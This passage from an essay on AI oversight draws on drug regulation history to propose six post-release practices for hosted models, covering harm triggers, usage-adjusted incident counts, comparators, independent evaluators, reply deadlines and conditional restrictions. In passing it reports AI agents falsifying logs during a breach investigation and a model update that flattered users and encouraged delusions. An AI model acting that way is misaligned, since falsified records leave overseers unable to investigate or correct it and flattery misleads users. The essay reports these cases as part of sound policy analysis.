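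An AI agent can also cause harm through its own actions, and drug monitoring offers little help with overseeing those actions. In the Hugging Face breach, agents falsified some of the logs that investigators needed. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) concludes that oversight must cover which tools an agent may use, which actions need approval, how the operator logs them, and who is accountable for harm.

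Drug and AI limits also take effect at very different speeds. The developer of a hosted model can change it for everyone within hours and reverse a mistake the next day, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a company withdrawing a drug. But nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them. Ansari notes that a model running on a customer's own computer is not subject to controls that depend on a commercial platform, and that further training can remove its built-in safeguards. Copies of a model also don't run out, as supplies of a withdrawn drug eventually do, so most of the protection for open-weight models has to come before publication.

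### Six practices for hosted models

The table pairs six practices with drug and AI cases. "Inference" means the lesson comes from the drug cases, not from the AI literature cited here.

| Practice | Drug case | AI case | Source of the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers set in advance | Rofecoxib after its 2002 label | GPT-4o update | Morley and colleagues; Bürger and colleagues |
| A count of users alongside reports | Cerivastatin | California's incident summaries | Inference |
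| A proper comparator | VIGOR | Fable 5 bypass | Bürger and colleagues, for medical AI |
| Analysis by people without a stake in sales | Alzheimer's trials | Hugging Face breach | Ansari; *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* |
| Deadlines for the developer's reply | Rofecoxib label talks | Fable 5 order | Inference |
| Intermediate restrictions with conditions for lifting them | Clozapine | OpenAI's paused internal model | Inference |

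### Triggers set in advance

After April 2002, no rule required the FDA to reconsider rofecoxib when a new study appeared. When OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, the company had no test for flattery that could block the launch. In both cases, people had to interpret worrying evidence when they already had reasons to continue.

Morley and colleagues want developers of medical AI to define failure in advance and to plan how to remove a failing system safely. Few such definitions exist yet, and Bürger and colleagues list the criteria for taking a system out of use as a subject for research.

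A trigger can be simple once there is something to count. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 random conversations a day and normally finds about 50 in which the model encourages a delusion. A trigger of 75 would go off by chance about once in five years, but would catch a doubling on the first day more than 99 percent of the time. A rise from 50 to 100 might mean that the model had become worse, or that more vulnerable people had started using it. For medical AI, Dolin and colleagues propose separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a decline in performance.

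To revise AI limits this way, developers need a reliable measure of the harm and someone with a duty to act on it. Hacking is a good place to start because a model either exploits a software flaw or fails to, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out. Tests for encouraging self-harm or helping to build a biological weapon are more contested.

Thresholds can also be too high. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let a judge suspend a model over an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. That threshold may suit a shutdown, but a regulator with no lower trigger for milder measures would be like an FDA that could withdraw drugs but not add warnings.

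### A count of users alongside reports

FDA scientists could see how dangerous cerivastatin was only after they divided the number of reported deaths by the number of prescriptions. From 2027, California will publish anonymised summaries of AI incidents, and readers will have the same difficulty judging the danger of AI systems if the summaries do not include how much the systems are used.

If the agents of two hypothetical models had each caused 40 reported break-ins, but one model had carried out two billion tasks and the other 50 million, the rates would be 0.02 and 0.8 per million tasks, a fortyfold difference. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists usage data and incident data as separate kinds of monitoring information, so the two kinds of data this calculation needs are already familiar.

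Developers would have to give the regulator usage figures in a common unit, but AI has no obvious equivalent of the patient-year. Ten thousand short chats may expose people to less risk than one agent that works unsupervised for a week. The best unit might depend on the harm, with tasks, hours of unsupervised work and actions outside the developer's systems as candidates. Reporting would still be incomplete, so regulators should distrust small differences, as Psaty and colleagues did with drugs. The count would also miss copies of open-weight models running on private computers.

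### A proper comparator

Because VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen rather than a placebo, doctors argued for years over whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic used other AI models for comparison and reported that several less capable ones found the same software flaws. That was a sensible way to test whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Testing whether AI models as a group make attacks more common requires a comparison with people who don't have their help, much as APPROVe needed a placebo group.

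Comparing each model only with its predecessor or rivals also lets risk creep up. If a rule allows each release to be up to 25 percent riskier than the last, and each one is 20 percent riskier, the fifth release after the starting model carries about 2.5 times the original risk:

1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5

A fixed reference model would prevent this. Developers of hosted models can also randomly choose some users to keep the old version for a few weeks, a comparison that drug companies can rarely make after approval. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group first, but it measured whether users liked the answers. The comparison would have to count harms and run long enough for them to appear. Bürger and colleagues recommend choosing the comparator early in development, before anyone knows which choice will make the product look better.

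### Analysis by people without a stake in sales

Merck reported deaths from the Alzheimer's trials to the FDA in a way that made rofecoxib look safer than the count by the company's own statistician did. Unlike Merck, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had no product to sell, but OpenAI set the terms of their review.

Ansari prefers aviation as the model for revising AI limits. Airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate institutions, and the system separates reporting from liability so that people are less afraid to report. Separate institutions would have helped with rofecoxib too, since the FDA office that approved the drug also decided whether to restrict it.

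The News International reports that Anthropic's draft bill would allow AI companies to pay evaluators from a government registry if the payment did not depend on the result. The FDA's review fees don't depend on the result either, but suspicion of the agency persists. A company that chooses its evaluator has additional influence over it, because the company can hire someone else next time. California's recommendation that the state might assign auditors addresses that problem directly.

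Evaluators would also need a legal right to see the logs, and a copy that neither the developer nor its agents can alter. Part of this exists already. According to Ansari, Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that also offers other companies' models, keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for designated models, including Claude Mythos and Fable, whatever the developer's own policy. Google competes with Anthropic, Claude's developer, and earns money from the service, so it could hold the evidence but should not judge it.

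### Deadlines for the developer's reply

After the FDA sent Merck a draft warning about heart risks in October 2001, the two sides negotiated for six months. A 2007 law now sets deadlines for such talks.

The order on Fable 5 had the opposite fault. It took effect at once, gave Anthropic too little detail to respond to it, and ended only after private talks. Acting quickly was reasonable if officials feared an attack, but neither Anthropic nor outside experts could check the government's reasons.

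For a reply deadline to work, the regulator would have to state its evidence in writing, and a default limit would have to take effect if the developer did not answer. The developer of a hosted model could usually send a first reply within days. The reporting deadlines in California and the EU serve a different purpose because they run from an incident, not from a regulator's question. The regulator also needs a deadline for acting on a safety signal, and the FDA still has none.

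### Restrictions with conditions for lifting them

Rofecoxib went from a cautious label straight to withdrawal. Clozapine stayed on sale for decades under a blood-testing programme, which the FDA ended after asking whether patients still needed it. OpenAI also took a step between a pause and full access when it restored limited access to its paused internal model, but it published too little for outsiders to judge whether the model was ready.

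The government's restrictions had the same gap. Londoño (2026) wrote in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that, for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes licensing AI, but his complaint does not depend on that view, because a company cannot work towards a condition that nobody has stated.

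Whoever imposes a restriction would have to write down at the start the test for ending it and who will judge the result. The developer would also need a way to restrict access without a total shutdown. Anthropic could limit Mythos 5 to selected partners but could not check the nationality of Fable 5's users. The restriction would also need precise wording, because companies use the same terms for different safeguards. Ansari notes that OpenAI offers its moderation filter as a separate service that customers must choose to call, while Google offers filters with adjustable thresholds. An order to "use output filtering" could therefore have little effect. The fentanyl programme had a similar flaw because it tested doctors' knowledge but did not check their patients.

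### Too slow and too costly?

In Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* ("An 'FDA' for AI: is it a workable idea?"), the analyst Alan Al-Qareh objects to Hinton's proposal on the grounds that a drug takes ten years to get from the laboratory to the patient, while a new generation makes an AI model outdated within six months. He adds that compliance might cost up to $1 billion, which only the largest companies could afford, and that models from countries without such rules would overtake the rest. He would instead make developers buy insurance and pay for the harm they cause. Hinton accepts that drug approval costs about $1 billion, but regards something comparable as the minimum for AI.

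*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval scheme for AI would be more flexible than earlier ones because Congress could let an agency adapt the rules. The FDA spent 22 months on one label, which is a reason to doubt this prediction. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cites thalidomide, a drug that caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies. The disaster is a strong argument for testing before sale, but it does not show how much testing is justified for a particular AI model.

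Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance and liability work only for harms that a company can pay for afterwards, which excludes a catastrophe. Merck's settlement with patients, for example, could not undo a heart attack. The article also says that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, most of it non-cancellable, which gives the company a strong reason to avoid a pause. Merck did withdraw rofecoxib within a week, but only after a placebo trial had made the drug's risk hard to dispute.

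Londoño expects a licensing agency to fall under the influence of large companies or to punish firms that the government dislikes, but he thinks the improvised restrictions on Fable 5 were worse than a formal process, which would at least have to give technical reasons and allow appeals. Just Security objects that voluntary review cannot bind a developer that refuses to take part. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described growing support for a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body might move faster than a government agency, but its independence from the companies that fund it would be open to the same doubts as the evaluators' independence.

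Most of the cost and delay that these objections cite comes from trials before approval. The six practices apply after release and rely largely on data that developers of hosted models already hold, so they should cost far less. Regulators could spare small developers by requiring usage counts only above a certain number of users. The short life of AI models is also a reason to settle disputes faster rather than ignore them. A dispute as long as the one over rofecoxib's label would outlast three generations of models, so a regulator would need to impose provisional limits in the meantime.
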